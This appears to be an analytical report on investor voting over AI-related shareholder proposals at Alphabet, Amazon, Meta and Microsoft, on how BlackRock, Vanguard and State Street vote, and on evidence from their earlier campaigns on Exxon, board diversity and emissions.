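Nvidia has largely avoided AI proposals. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) lists the AI proposals it had identified by 21 May 2026, with entries for Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart but none for Nvidia.

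A few of these proposals come close to addressing whether a company is developing AI safely. The request to Alphabet's audit committee covered "responsible development", but its stated concern was human rights. The proposals on training data mention harm to the public, but only from misused data. No proposal put to shareholders has addressed the risk that a developer is training a model it can't control.

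One reason is that shareholders must usually submit proposals about four months before the company sends out its ballot. Those on the spring 2026 ballots were submitted around the end of 2025, well before the security incidents, training pauses and calls for a slower pace in the summer and autumn of 2026. Microsoft's meeting is the first at any of the five companies since then, but its deadline for proposals also fell before most of these events. The 2027 ballots will be the first real test of whether shareholders want to raise these issues.

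### The results

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The table shows the main results and estimated support among outside shareholders. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| What the proposal asked for | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Outside support, latest vote (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
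| Report on data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | 31–38% |
| Report on data used for AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26–30% |
| Report on climate commitments and data centres | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | 21% |
| Report on climate commitments and data centres | Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.4% | 19–23% |
| Report on climate commitments and data centres | Meta | – | 6.9% | 18–20% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | – | 9.3% | 23–29% |
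| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | – | 3.7% | 9–12% |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | – | 1.5% | 4–5% |
| Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Microsoft | Over 26% | Vote due 8 December | Over 26% |

The Alphabet estimates use the vote counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official results. The lower estimate excludes only the two founders' votes, and the higher one excludes all the ten-vote Class B shares, on the assumption that their holders sided with the board. Both use actual turnout, so they are higher than they would be if every outside share were counted as voted. For Meta, the low end of the range is based on full turnout among outside shares, and the high end on 80% turnout.

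Average support fell between 2025 and 2026 mainly because the 2026 ballots included some very unpopular proposals, so the drop is little evidence of a change in investors' opinions. Support for the data proposal hardly changed at Alphabet or Meta, and support for the climate proposals fell by one or two points. Glass Lewis counted at least ten AI proposals in 2026. If there were exactly ten, leaving out the three least popular raises the average from 7.6% to about 10%, slightly above the 2025 figure.

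The drop from 2024 to 2025 is larger and harder to explain. Each year had fewer than ten proposals, so a few popular ones could have raised the 2024 average by several points. But *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, Stewart's study for the fund research firm Morningstar, found that support for environmental and social proposals at large US companies also fell, from 15.2% in 2024 to 11.6% in 2025. The drop for AI proposals was probably part of the same decline.

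Some proposals did better with independent shareholders. Majority Action, which campaigns for shareholders to use their votes on such issues, counted 18 AI proposals across all companies in the 2025 season (*AI Stewardship in Motion*, 2026). Eight received more than 20% of the independent vote, and five received more than 30%. That is short of a majority, but companies often pay attention to opposition on that scale.

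### Amazon's 0.001% vote

The AI proposal for a worker council at Amazon received 0.001% support, according to Glass Lewis, which treats the result as evidence that investors are reluctant to override boards. A simpler explanation may be that the proposal wasn't in Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which lists four other shareholder proposals, numbered 4 to 7. Joan Morris, a warehouse worker from Georgia, presented the council proposal from the floor of the meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026).

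Shareholders who vote in advance can't normally support a proposal that someone raises at the meeting, and the company's representatives usually cast those shares as the board recommends. Amazon (2026) reported about 7.9 billion votes for, against or abstaining on the election of Jeff Bezos as a director. If a similar number of votes were counted on the worker council proposal, 0.001% would be about 79,000 shares, which a handful of people at the meeting could own.

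The figure is therefore not evidence of what the Big Three think of a worker council. If Glass Lewis included it in the 2026 average, it also lowers that average. With ten proposals, the other nine would average 8.4%.

Amazon's ballot was short partly because the company kept proposals off it. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven proposals, and none went to a vote. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve, but four still reached the ballot because the SEC was then reviewing such requests. Some investors responded by campaigning against the directors they held responsible. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026) includes their complaint that the board had failed to engage with the people who filed proposals.

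### How the three managers voted

US funds report each vote on Form N-PX, which covers the 12 months to June and is due by the end of August. EIN Presswire's *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* uses these filings to compare managers' votes in the year to June 2025. That period includes Microsoft's December 2024 meeting and the spring 2025 meetings of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The table converts the review's percentages into numbers of proposals. The last row, on candidates nominated by a rival investor to oppose the board's own, uses figures from the data firm Diligent, reported in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025).

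| Votes at US companies, 2025 | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental proposals supported | 0 of 71 | 2 of 67 | 6 of 73 |
| Social proposals supported | 0 of 142 | 4 of 153 | 18 of 140 |
| Votes in favour of directors | 96.6% | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Rival board candidates supported | 8.6% | 14% | 11% |

Vanguard supported no environmental or social proposals that year. It therefore opposed any AI proposal that counted as social, and almost certainly opposed the data-centre proposal at Amazon, which was environmental. BlackRock supported six of 220 environmental and social proposals, so it probably opposed nearly all of those on AI. State Street supported about one in nine, so its votes on AI are less certain.

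The count excludes proposals classed as opposing environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which usually come from conservative groups. It may therefore leave out the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal on AI data, which had the most outside support at both Alphabet and Meta.

Alphabet's 2026 vote counts show that some of the managers can't have supported certain proposals, because those proposals received fewer votes than the managers cast. Vanguard held about 530 million of the voting Class A shares at the end of 2025. BlackRock held about 440 million and could vote roughly 400 million of them. State Street held about 220 million.

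| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Votes in favour | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water use and AI | 185 million | Did not support | Did not support | Did not support |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 461 million | Did not support | Very unlikely to have supported | Unclear |
| Climate commitments and data centres | 907 million | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 million | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
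| Data used for AI | 1,511 million | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

If BlackRock supported the audit committee proposal, it cast nearly nine in ten of the votes in favour. Vanguard and BlackRock can't both have supported the climate proposal, because together they cast more than 907 million votes. These deductions assume that each manager voted nearly all its shares the same way, though a few clients or funds may have voted differently.

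If all three managers opposed the data proposal, as seems likely from their 2025 record, then between 40% and 53% of the other outside votes at Alphabet were in favour, compared with the official result of 12%.

At Amazon, the data-centre proposal received fewer votes than the Big Three cast, so they can't all have supported it. If all three opposed it, it won about 27% of the remaining outside votes.

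Microsoft is the one company where the Big Three's votes may have changed a result. If all three opposed the proposal on customers' misuse, about 35% of the other votes supported it, and adding the Big Three's 26% of all votes would have brought support to roughly 52%. That margin is too small to be sure, because if State Street, with about 5% of the votes, already supported the proposal, adding the other two managers' votes would have brought support to only about 47%. Even so, the proposal came much closer to a majority than any AI proposal at Amazon has, and a similar result in December 2026 would mean that the Big Three's choice had mattered again.

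### How they vote on directors and other matters

The Big Three support boards on nearly everything. Stewart found that on average they backed 98.7% of management resolutions at large and mid-sized US companies in 2025, up from 96.0% in 2023. They backed 7.5% of shareholder resolutions, compared with 28.8% for the 40 managers in the study outside the ten largest. Because the Big Three own so many shares, their opposition lowers the official level of support for nearly every shareholder proposal.

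State Street's figure of 89.2% for directors doesn't contradict this, because it covers US companies of every size, and shareholders oppose directors more often at small ones. The Big Three oppose directors much less often at the largest companies, which include all the AI companies.

Goswami reported that only one campaign for rival directors won the support of all three managers in 2025. Index funds had helped activist investors win several well-known campaigns in the 2010s and early 2020s. State Street declined to comment on its record, and Vanguard and BlackRock did not respond.

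Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds recovered from 24.3% to 27.9% in 2026, according to data from Broadridge, a firm that processes votes (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Much of the rise is probably due to a change in the mix of proposals, because 47% fewer environmental and social proposals went to a vote, and these usually get low support.

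*2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), from Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, shows the same divide. At technology companies in 2026, corporate governance proposals averaged 37% support, while environmental and social proposals each averaged 13%. Directors of these companies averaged 94.3%. AI proposals usually count as social or environmental, so they fall into the categories with less support.

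The election of Alphabet's directors shows how little AI has affected these votes. Roger Ferguson chairs both the audit committee and the new Risk and Compliance Committee, so he has as much responsibility for AI risk as any outside director. In 2026 he received 98.5% of the vote. The 172 million votes against him were fewer than State Street alone holds, so very probably none of the three managers opposed him. John Hennessy, the board's chairman, did worse. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that his support was 54% excluding the Class B votes. But he also chairs the governance committee, and most of the other directors with weak results had served for a long time, so investors were apparently objecting to how Alphabet runs its board rather than how it develops AI.

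### Investors who voted the other way

Other fund managers voted differently on the same proposals in 2025. According to EIN Presswire, Nuveen supported 48% of environmental proposals, and Northern Trust, Morgan Stanley and Nuveen each supported between 31% and 33% of social ones. Northern Trust manages a lot of money in index funds, so running them doesn't automatically lead to low support. Stewart found that US sustainable funds supported 37% of shareholder resolutions and eight large European managers supported 47%, although both groups' support had fallen since 2023.

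Savers may also be more sympathetic to AI proposals than their managers are. When PensionBee, a British pension provider, asked its customers about the proposal for an AI committee at Amazon, 45% were in favour. FF News reported that the proposal received 10% of the shareholder vote. Customers who answer one provider's survey aren't a fair sample of shareholders, but the gap is large.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a harder case for critics of the Big Three. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, has published detailed expectations on AI, and Majority Action presents it as a leader on the subject. Yet it voted against the data-centre proposal at Amazon in 2026, explaining that Amazon did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. It also supported every Amazon director, including those other investors were campaigning against.

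An investor that takes AI seriously can therefore vote against an AI proposal. Norges Bank differs in giving its reason beside the vote, so Amazon and other shareholders can see what would change its mind. It has also separately published what it expects from companies that develop AI, including strong risk management, human oversight and control, and a board that is accountable for the results. Legal & General, a British manager with a large index business, has similar expectations and asks companies to name a director or committee responsible for AI risk.

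Some pension funds go further and consider AI when voting on directors. The British railway pension fund Railpen says it will consider opposing the director responsible for AI if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and poor governance. It will also consider supporting proposals on AI. The San Francisco employees' pension fund and Vermont's pension commission may oppose directors too, but only after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, so their rules would not penalize a company for taking a dangerous risk that happened to cause no such harm.

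### What the Big Three have said about AI

As of February 2026, none of the 25 largest US fund managers mentioned AI explicitly in its voting policy, according to Majority Action, which wants managers to do more. That includes BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. None of the 25 largest US public pension funds did either. The finding covers only voting policies, and a manager can still oppose a director for neglecting a serious risk that its policy doesn't name. But companies then have no way to know which AI practices would lose them votes.

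The law firm Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that all three managers removed references to board diversity from their policies and reduced what they expect companies to disclose about sustainability. It mentions no new expectation on AI among the changes.

The managers also publish yearly reports on their meetings with companies. All three had released their latest editions by May 2026 (Romanek, 2026, *The “Big 3” Institutional Investors Publish Their 2025 Stewardship Reports*). BlackRock published separate reports for the stewardship teams that handle its index funds and its active funds. The reports cover 2025, so they can't include the managers' responses to the incidents and training pauses of 2026.

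The three don't appear to have commented publicly, as shareholders, on those events or on the calls to slow development. They may have raised these matters with the companies, but they haven't told other shareholders that they want slower development, more outside testing or stricter conditions for releasing a model. No vote so far has required them to take a position.

### Do low votes mean that they don't care?

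Fund managers usually defend their votes by arguing that proposals are too prescriptive, that directors are better placed to decide, and that private meetings achieve more than public votes. All three arguments could be true of AI, and the record allows a partial check.

Glass Lewis favours the argument that prescriptive proposals attract less support. The request to change the audit committee's duties received 3.7% of the vote at Alphabet, while the request for a report on training data, which would leave the board free to decide what to do, received 12.3%. But the water proposal also asked only for a report, and it received 1.5%. Who files a proposal and how they argue for it seem to matter as well. Inspire Investing, a Christian fund manager, argued for the water report on the grounds of shareholder value, but most investors who care about water use are probably more concerned about the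 environment.

The argument also doesn't fit the Big Three's overall record very well. Vanguard supported none of the 213 proposals, while a manager that judged each one on its merits would probably have supported a few, as most of its competitors did. Vanguard may apply a test so strict that no request for a report on AI can pass, however modest. In that case, better drafting won't help the people who file these proposals, and a proposal on dangerous capabilities would probably fail too.

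Trust in directors explains more of their voting. The Big Three side with boards on almost every question of business strategy, which includes whether to train or release a model. They trust boards less when those boards try to weaken shareholders' rights. Cooley found that in 2024 and 2025 BlackRock supported only 25% of companies' proposals to move their legal home to Nevada, Vanguard 17% and State Street none. Critics say Nevada's law gives shareholders less protection. At Alphabet, the 2026 vote counts show that at least one of the Big Three, and possibly all of them, defied the board by supporting one vote per share.

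The three managers are willing to oppose a board, but they have done so to protect their own rights as shareholders. To win their votes, a proposal on AI safety would probably have to present the danger as a failure of governance, such as a board that never receives the results of safety tests. They would see a request to slow down as shareholders taking over management's job.

Nobody outside the meetings can properly check the claim about private work. The Big Three were probably among the investors who discussed AI with Meta, but Meta's account doesn't show whether they asked for more caution or faster returns on its spending.

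The clearest change on AI oversight at any of the five companies is the new committee Alphabet created in October 2025, which met once that year. Alphabet created it months before the vote on the audit committee proposal, and probably before the deadline for proposals. This makes it doubtful that the proposal prompted the change, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests it did. The committee could equally have been a response to regulators, lawsuits or private pressure from large shareholders.

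Private pressure can work without leaving public evidence, so the lack of visible results doesn't prove that the managers did nothing. But a public vote affects the company in a way that a private meeting doesn't. When a reporter asked Amazon about the 2026 data-centre proposal, the company pointed out that the proposal had received less support than the year before. Any manager that opposed the proposal while pressing Amazon in private helped give the company that answer.

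## Have index funds changed how companies handle other risks?

Shareholder pressure over AI is too recent to have measurable results, but the Big Three have pressed companies on other matters for longer. In 2021 they helped elect three outsiders to ExxonMobil's board. Their campaign for more women on boards increased the number across the US market, and there is weaker evidence that they got companies to cut carbon emissions. Since 2021 they have withdrawn most of their support for environmental and social proposals.

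### The ExxonMobil contest

Engine No. 1, an investment firm, opened in December 2020 with about $250 million and tried to win four of the twelve seats on the board of ExxonMobil, one of the world's largest oil companies. It owned 0.02% of the shares. According to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021), the firm complained that Exxon's returns were poor, its board lacked experience in the energy industry, and it was slow to prepare for a world that burns less oil. Exxon pointed to its investment in capturing carbon. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2021), Engine No. 1 replied that carbon capture was unlikely to spare any major oil company from transforming its business if the world cut emissions quickly.

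After talks with the investment firm D.E. Shaw, Exxon appointed three new directors to try to avoid the vote. Glass Lewis and another voting adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), still recommended some of Engine No. 1's candidates, and several large public pension funds backed the campaign. Individual investors, who usually side with management, owned about 47% of the shares, so Engine No. 1 needed support from most of the big institutions.

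According to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021), BlackRock held 6.7% of Exxon, and Vanguard and State Street held 13.9% between them. That is about the same combined stake as the three have in the large AI companies now. They did not vote alike:

| Engine No. 1's candidate | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Goff, a former oil executive | For | For | Not supported | Elected |
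| Kaisa Hietala, who ran a renewable fuels business | For | For | For | Elected |
| Alexander Karsner, a former US energy official | For | Not supported | For | Elected |
| Anders Runevad | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Not elected |

Karsner would have lost if either BlackRock or State Street, two of the Big Three, had withheld its votes from him. He beat the closest Exxon candidate by 72.7 million votes, or 1.7% of the company's shares. BlackRock held 283 million shares, and State Street held about 239 million, by subtraction from Morningstar's figures. The two managers together supplied at most 43% of his votes, so he also needed the pension funds and other investors.

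The Big Three presented their choice as a business decision. BlackRock said it was worried about Exxon's strategy and long-term financial performance, and Vanguard said the new directors would improve the board's mix of skills. ISS also concluded that Engine No. 1's main argument was about operating performance. BlackRock wanted a better board but did not want new management. It voted to keep the chief executive, Darren Woods, which annoyed environmental groups, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*.

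Exxon's later actions are harder to credit to the vote. In January 2022 it announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal leaves out the much larger emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells, and other oil companies set similar goals without losing a board contest. The new directors may have improved how Exxon plans and spends, but they did not turn it away from oil. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

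### The campaign for women on boards

Campaigns aimed at many companies are better evidence than one famous contest, which may be a fluke. In March 2017 State Street placed a bronze statue of a girl in front of Wall Street's charging bull. It also announced that it would vote against the director in charge of choosing board candidates at companies that had no women on the board and were doing nothing about it. Vanguard followed in August 2017 with a vaguer open letter. In February 2018 BlackRock wrote into its voting policy that it expected at least two women on every board.

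Pension funds and campaign groups had asked companies for years to put more women on their boards, with little effect. Many companies ignored State Street too at first, but by July 2017 it had voted against directors at 400 companies, according to *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). The share of targeted directors that State Street opposed rose from about 20% to nearly 70%. BlackRock's share rose from about 7% to nearly 30% by 2019.

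Women's share of US board seats grew from 13.1% in 2016 to 19.7% in 2019. To find out how much of this the campaigns caused, Gormley and colleagues compared companies in which the Big Three held larger and smaller stakes before the campaigns began. In simplified form, they estimated:

women's share of the board = β × (Big Three stake in 2016) × (1 after 2016, 0 before) + a constant for each company + a constant for each year

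The company constants remove lasting differences between companies, and the year constants remove changes that affected every board. A positive β means boards changed more where the Big Three had more votes. The full model also allows for companies that started with no women or only one on their boards.

β was positive and statistically significant. A company whose Big Three stake was 8.6 percentage points larger, the typical spread between companies, added about 0.10 more women a year, against an average of 0.13. By 2019 a company with the average stake of 13% had gained 3.9 points more than the model predicts for one with no Big Three stake. That is 59% of the whole increase. When the calculation allows larger companies to follow a different trend, the figure falls to 35%.

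The "Me Too" movement against sexual harassment, which spread in October 2017, put pressure on the same large, visible companies and may explain some of the new women directors. The timing makes it less likely to explain all of them. State Street's stake in a company predicted new women directors as early as 2017, when only State Street's campaign was fully under way, while BlackRock's stake predicted them only from 2018. Each manager's stake also mattered most at the kind of company it had targeted.

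Gormley and colleagues treat their estimate as a minimum because it misses the effect on companies in which the Big Three held small stakes. ISS, for example, adopted a similar voting policy and said the managers' campaigns had influenced its decision. Gormley and colleagues also found that women became more likely to chair board committees, which suggests that the appointments weren't merely symbolic.

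At companies with dual-class shares, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise because only 6.7% of the companies had such shares, but one would expect a smaller effect there if the campaigns worked through votes.

### Carbon emissions

*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) used a similar idea to study pollution, combining emissions data for 2005 to 2018 with lists of the companies that the Big Three said they had met. The Big Three were more likely to meet companies with high emissions, even after allowing for company size. BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies in a year and State Street with 686. Vanguard reported 356 in half a year.

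They then tested whether companies emitted less in the year after the Big Three's stake grew. Among members of the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in rich countries, emissions were about 2% lower after a typical increase of about two percentage points. They found no such pattern among smaller companies. The pattern appeared only once the Big Three held more than 3% or 4% of a company, and it was strongest in the last years of the period, when the managers were promising to do more about climate change. BlackRock and State Street accounted for the pattern. Vanguard, which made its promises last, showed no clear effect in the main test.

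Emissions might have fallen for another reason that also attracted index funds, so Ormazabal and colleagues added a test that comes close to a natural experiment. Each year FTSE Russell ranks US companies by market value and puts the top 1,000 in the Russell 1000 index and the next 2,000 in the Russell 2000. The companies ranked 1,000th and 1,001st are nearly identical, but the first is among the smallest in its index and the second is among the largest in its own. Index funds therefore hold much more of the second company. Its larger Big Three stake is nearly accidental, so any later difference in the two companies' behaviour probably comes from their owners.

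This test suggests that each extra percentage point of Big Three ownership reduced emissions by 5% to 7%. The main test's most cautious estimate is 1%. Ormazabal and colleagues warn against applying the larger figure to all companies, since the firms near the cut-off are American and mid-sized. They also say their evidence does not prove that the Big Three caused the reductions.

The 2% cut may also not be real, because the data provider estimated emissions for companies that did not report them, and a company can lower its own total by selling a dirty plant to someone else. Even if it is real, it is a modest, one-time cut that follows a rise in ownership. The paper cites a UN-commissioned estimate that world emissions would have to fall by about 5% every year to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

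### Do index funds watch companies at all?

Economists have used the same gap between the Russell indexes to study whether index funds change how companies are governed, and have reached opposite answers. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) found that index-tracking mutual funds held stakes about 66% larger in companies just inside the Russell 2000 than in companies just outside it. The companies just inside also had more independent directors and were less likely to have dual-class shares. A typical increase in index-fund ownership (one standard deviation) raised the yearly chance that a company would drop its "poison pill", a defence against takeovers, by 3.5 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 4%.

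Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues disagree in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2018). They found that when ISS and a company's management took different sides on a vote, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely than active funds to vote with management. The gap was 11.4 points on executive pay. If index funds were winning changes in private, they might support management proposals they had helped to shape, but they would not have the same reason to oppose other shareholders' proposals. The study found that index funds sided with management on both kinds of proposal.

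They also followed companies that moved between the Russell indexes after 2006. More index-fund ownership made shareholder proposals 17% less likely to pass and weakened the link between executives' pay and the share price. It did not increase board independence or reduce takeover defences, contrary to what Appel and colleagues had found.

The dispute is partly technical. FTSE Russell ranks companies by its own measure of market value, which outside researchers can only approximate. Near the cut-off, a small error can put a company on the wrong side, and Heath and colleagues argue that this biased the earlier studies. Appel and colleagues got similar results when they changed the controls and the range of companies, and found no effect at invented cut-offs. Ormazabal and colleagues used a newer and more accurate approximation for their emissions test, so the criticism applies less to that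 test.

The later work has the better design for this test, but it doesn't overturn the board-diversity result, which doesn't rely on the Russell cut-off. The findings are consistent if index funds usually leave companies alone but can impose a standard rule when they choose to. Even Appel and colleagues found little effect on executive pay, debt or investment, where an investor has to understand the individual company. Deciding whether to release an AI model also requires that understanding. The companies near the Russell cut-off are also far smaller than any of the five AI companies, so neither paper provides much evidence about how companies that large would respond.

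### The fall in support after 2021

The Exxon vote came near the peak of the Big Three's interest in these issues. The US figures for 2021 to 2023 below come from the data firm Diligent, as reported in *BlackRock, Vanguard, and State Street turned against environmental and social proposals* (Gordon and Murray, 2023). The US figures for 2025 combine the environmental and social votes in the EIN Presswire review, which may classify proposals differently than Diligent does. The worldwide figures for BlackRock come from ESG Dive and Jessop's reporting for Reuters. A dash means these sources give no figure.

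| Proposals supported, season ending June | BlackRock, US | Vanguard, US | State Street, US | BlackRock, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41.3% | 29.6% | 43.7% | Over 40% |
| 2022 | 23.7% | 12% | 28.6% | About 21% |
| 2023 | 8.7% | 3% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 4% |
| 2025 | 2.7% | 0% | 11.3% | Under 2% |

The Big Three cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies, so the change in their voting would by itself have lowered average support for these proposals by roughly eight percentage points between 2021 and 2025. Most of this drop came before the AI proposals of 2024.

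BlackRock attributes its falling support to the quality of the proposals. In 2024 it said that most were "over-reaching, lacked economic merit" or were unlikely to increase long-term value. SEC staff had made it harder in November 2021 for companies to keep such proposals off the ballot, so more weak ones probably reached a vote. But extra weak proposals alone would have lowered the percentage BlackRock supported, not the number. Its percentages imply that it supported about 30 proposals in 2023 and 20 in 2024, and it supported 7 in 2025. Its rate of support fell in 2025 even though it voted on a quarter fewer proposals. State Street, voting in the same market, supported seven times as large a share as Vanguard in 2023, so the managers' own standards matter as well.

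Political pressure is the usual alternative explanation. Gordon and Murray called the fall a clear sign of backlash, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reported that political scrutiny had made investors reluctant to support such measures in public. Republican politicians accused the managers of using savers' money to attack the oil and coal industries, and a group of states later sued all three over coal. But the timing only partly fits this explanation. Each manager's largest yearly drop in percentage points came in the season that ended in June 2022, before nineteen Republican attorneys general sent BlackRock their well-known letter about its climate policies that August. There was already some pressure, since Texas had passed a law in 2021 against financial firms that boycott energy companies, but it was much weaker than it later became.

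The managers may also have changed their minds about the financial risk. Mayer Brown notes that companies now publish more about climate, which leaves less for shareholders to request. BlackRock's overall support for shareholder proposals held steady at about 11% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Global Voting Spotlight*, and it most often backed those that strengthened shareholders' rights. This preference would fit both a narrower view of which issues affect returns and a wish to avoid political trouble, since politicians were attacking climate and social votes but not votes on shareholders' rights.

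Weaker proposals probably explain part of the early drop in support, and politics more of the later one. Either way, the Big Three's support for a cause can disappear within two or three years. Even the women-on-boards campaign, their clearest success, is over as a stated policy, since all three had removed references to board diversity from their voting policies by 2026.

### Which of the conditions for success does AI meet?

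State Street's demand was simple, and anyone could check whether a company had met it by reading its list of directors. Carbon emissions are harder to measure, but they can be counted in tonnes, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Shareholders could instead ask for procedures, such as a board committee responsible for AI risk or outside testing before each release. But a company can follow a procedure without becoming safer, and outside shareholders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

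The three managers could make a credible threat against directors as easily as they did in 2017, by adding a sentence to their voting policies and then acting on it. None of them had mentioned AI in those policies by February 2026. The board-diversity results suggest that the votes matter more than the announcement, because many companies did nothing until State Street started voting against directors.

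A threat to vote against directors would be strongest at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where each share has one vote. Directors at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic would keep their seats even if index funds voted against them, but they might still care about their reputations. Gormley and colleagues found that directors who lost the support of at least one of the Big Three in 2017 or 2018 sat on an average of 1.51 boards in 2016 and 1.32 in 2019, a larger fall than other directors saw. This is a correlation, and weak directors might have lost seats anyway. But an outside director of Meta who wants a seat at a company with one vote per share has some reason to avoid a protest vote.

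Cost is the condition that AI development is least likely to meet. Appointing a different director costs a company almost nothing. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that companies can cut emissions a little through cheap changes such as better logistics and cleaner energy. Engine No. 1 argued that its plan would make Exxon more profitable. The demands that a shareholder might make of an AI company range from nearly free to very expensive:

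| Demand | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the company | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a board committee responsible for AI risk | Yes, in the company's annual documents | Very low | Women on boards |
| Have outsiders test models before release and publish the results | Partly; someone has to judge the tests | Low, unless the tests delay a release | Climate reporting |
| Delay or cancel a model that seems too dangerous | Rarely; the company holds most of the evidence | Possibly very high | None of these cases |

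The Big Three also had help at Exxon from Engine No. 1, which found the candidates, made the case and ran the campaign, so the fund managers only had to choose between names on a ballot. They are unlikely to start such a contest themselves. Heath and colleagues found no index fund that had used Schedule 13D, the form for holders who may seek to influence control, among the investors' filings they could match to individual funds.

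An investor who wanted to repeat the Exxon result could nominate people with AI safety experience to the board of Microsoft or Amazon and argue that the current directors lacked it. BlackRock and Vanguard accepted a similar argument about energy experience at Exxon in 2021. But Exxon's shareholders were also unhappy with its financial performance, and a challenger at a company with strong returns couldn't point to poor performance.

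## What does a fund manager gain or lose by confronting an AI company?

An index-fund manager that raised the value of a giant AI company by 1% would earn billions of dollars for its savers and a few million dollars a year for itself. Losing one large client could cost it more. Scholars disagree about whether such a small reward makes the Big Three watch companies carefully. Either way, the manager gains only by making the company more valuable, so it earns nothing from a demand that slows a profitable product unless the demand prevents a larger loss at the same company.

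### The manager's share of a gain

Fund managers charge savers a small percentage of their money every year. When a company in the fund becomes more valuable, the fees rise in proportion:

extra fees per year = fee rate × manager's stake × rise in the company's value

Suppose a manager holds 7% of a company worth $3 trillion, and the company's value rises by 1%, or $30 billion. The manager's savers gain $2.1 billion. At a fee of 0.05%, the manager earns about $1 million more a year for as long as the savers stay and the shares keep their value.

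Bebchuk and Hirst (2018), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, argued that this gap makes managers spend too little on stewardship. Let C be the cost of a piece of stewardship, ΔV the gain it should bring to the fund's stake, and θ the fraction of that gain the manager keeps through fees. Savers would want the work done whenever C < ΔV, but the manager profits only when C < θ × ΔV. When C falls between θ × ΔV and ΔV, the manager would lose money by doing work that benefits savers.

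In one example, a manager holds $1 billion of a company, and stewardship would raise the value of that stake by 0.1%, or $1 million. Savers would gain from any effort costing less than $1 million. If the manager keeps 0.5% of the gain, equal to five years of fees at 0.10%, it has no reason to spend more than $5,000.

Competition with other index funds doesn't give a manager a reason to confront an AI company. If Vanguard's efforts raise Microsoft's share price, every fund that tracks the same index gets the same gain without paying for the work. Vanguard can't raise its fee to recover the cost, because savers would get a better return from a rival that did nothing.

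The table applies the formula to a company worth $3 trillion, using the Big Three's stakes in Microsoft at the end of 2025. The average fees are Bebchuk and Hirst's 2017 figures for each manager's whole range of funds. They are too high for this purpose, especially at BlackRock, which also runs expensive active funds. The last column uses 0.04%, the lowest fee Vanguard charged individual savers in its S&P 500 fund in 2017.

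| Manager | Stake | Savers' gain from a 1% rise | Average fee, 2017 | Manager's extra fees per year | The same at a 0.04% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 9.7% | $2.9 billion | 0.10% | $2.9 million | $1.2 million |
| BlackRock | 8.0% | $2.4 billion | 0.25% | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| State Street | 4.0% | $1.2 billion | 0.16% | $1.9 million | $0.5 million |

These sums are tiny compared with the managers' total fees but large compared with the cost of paying someone to watch the company. Bebchuk and Hirst put the cost of one stewardship employee at $300,000 a year. Vanguard would recover that in extra fees if a $3 trillion company's value rose by 0.1% to 0.3%, and a smaller rise would be enough if the fees lasted several years. Bebchuk and Hirst's argument is therefore much stronger for a $1 billion holding than for the Big Three's stakes in the AI companies, which are at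 least a hundred times larger.

Whether the company's value rises or falls matters more here than by how much. The table shows what each manager would lose if a delayed model cut the company's value by 1%. Suppose instead that a safety rule costs the company 1% of its value but lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to 3%, and that the disaster would destroy 30% of the company's value. The rule saves 0.6% on average and costs 1%, so a manager who looked only at this company would oppose it. A manager who also counted the disaster's harm to the other companies it owns could come to support the rule.

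### The size of the stewardship teams

Bebchuk and Hirst used team sizes from October 2017 to estimate how much attention a company could expect.

| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 33 | 21 | 11 |
| Companies held worldwide | 17,309 | 18,900 | 17,337 |
| Companies per employee | 525 | 900 | 1,576 |
| Estimated yearly cost of the team | $9.9 million | $6.3 million | $3.3 million |
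| Cost as a share of fees from managing shares | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.11% |

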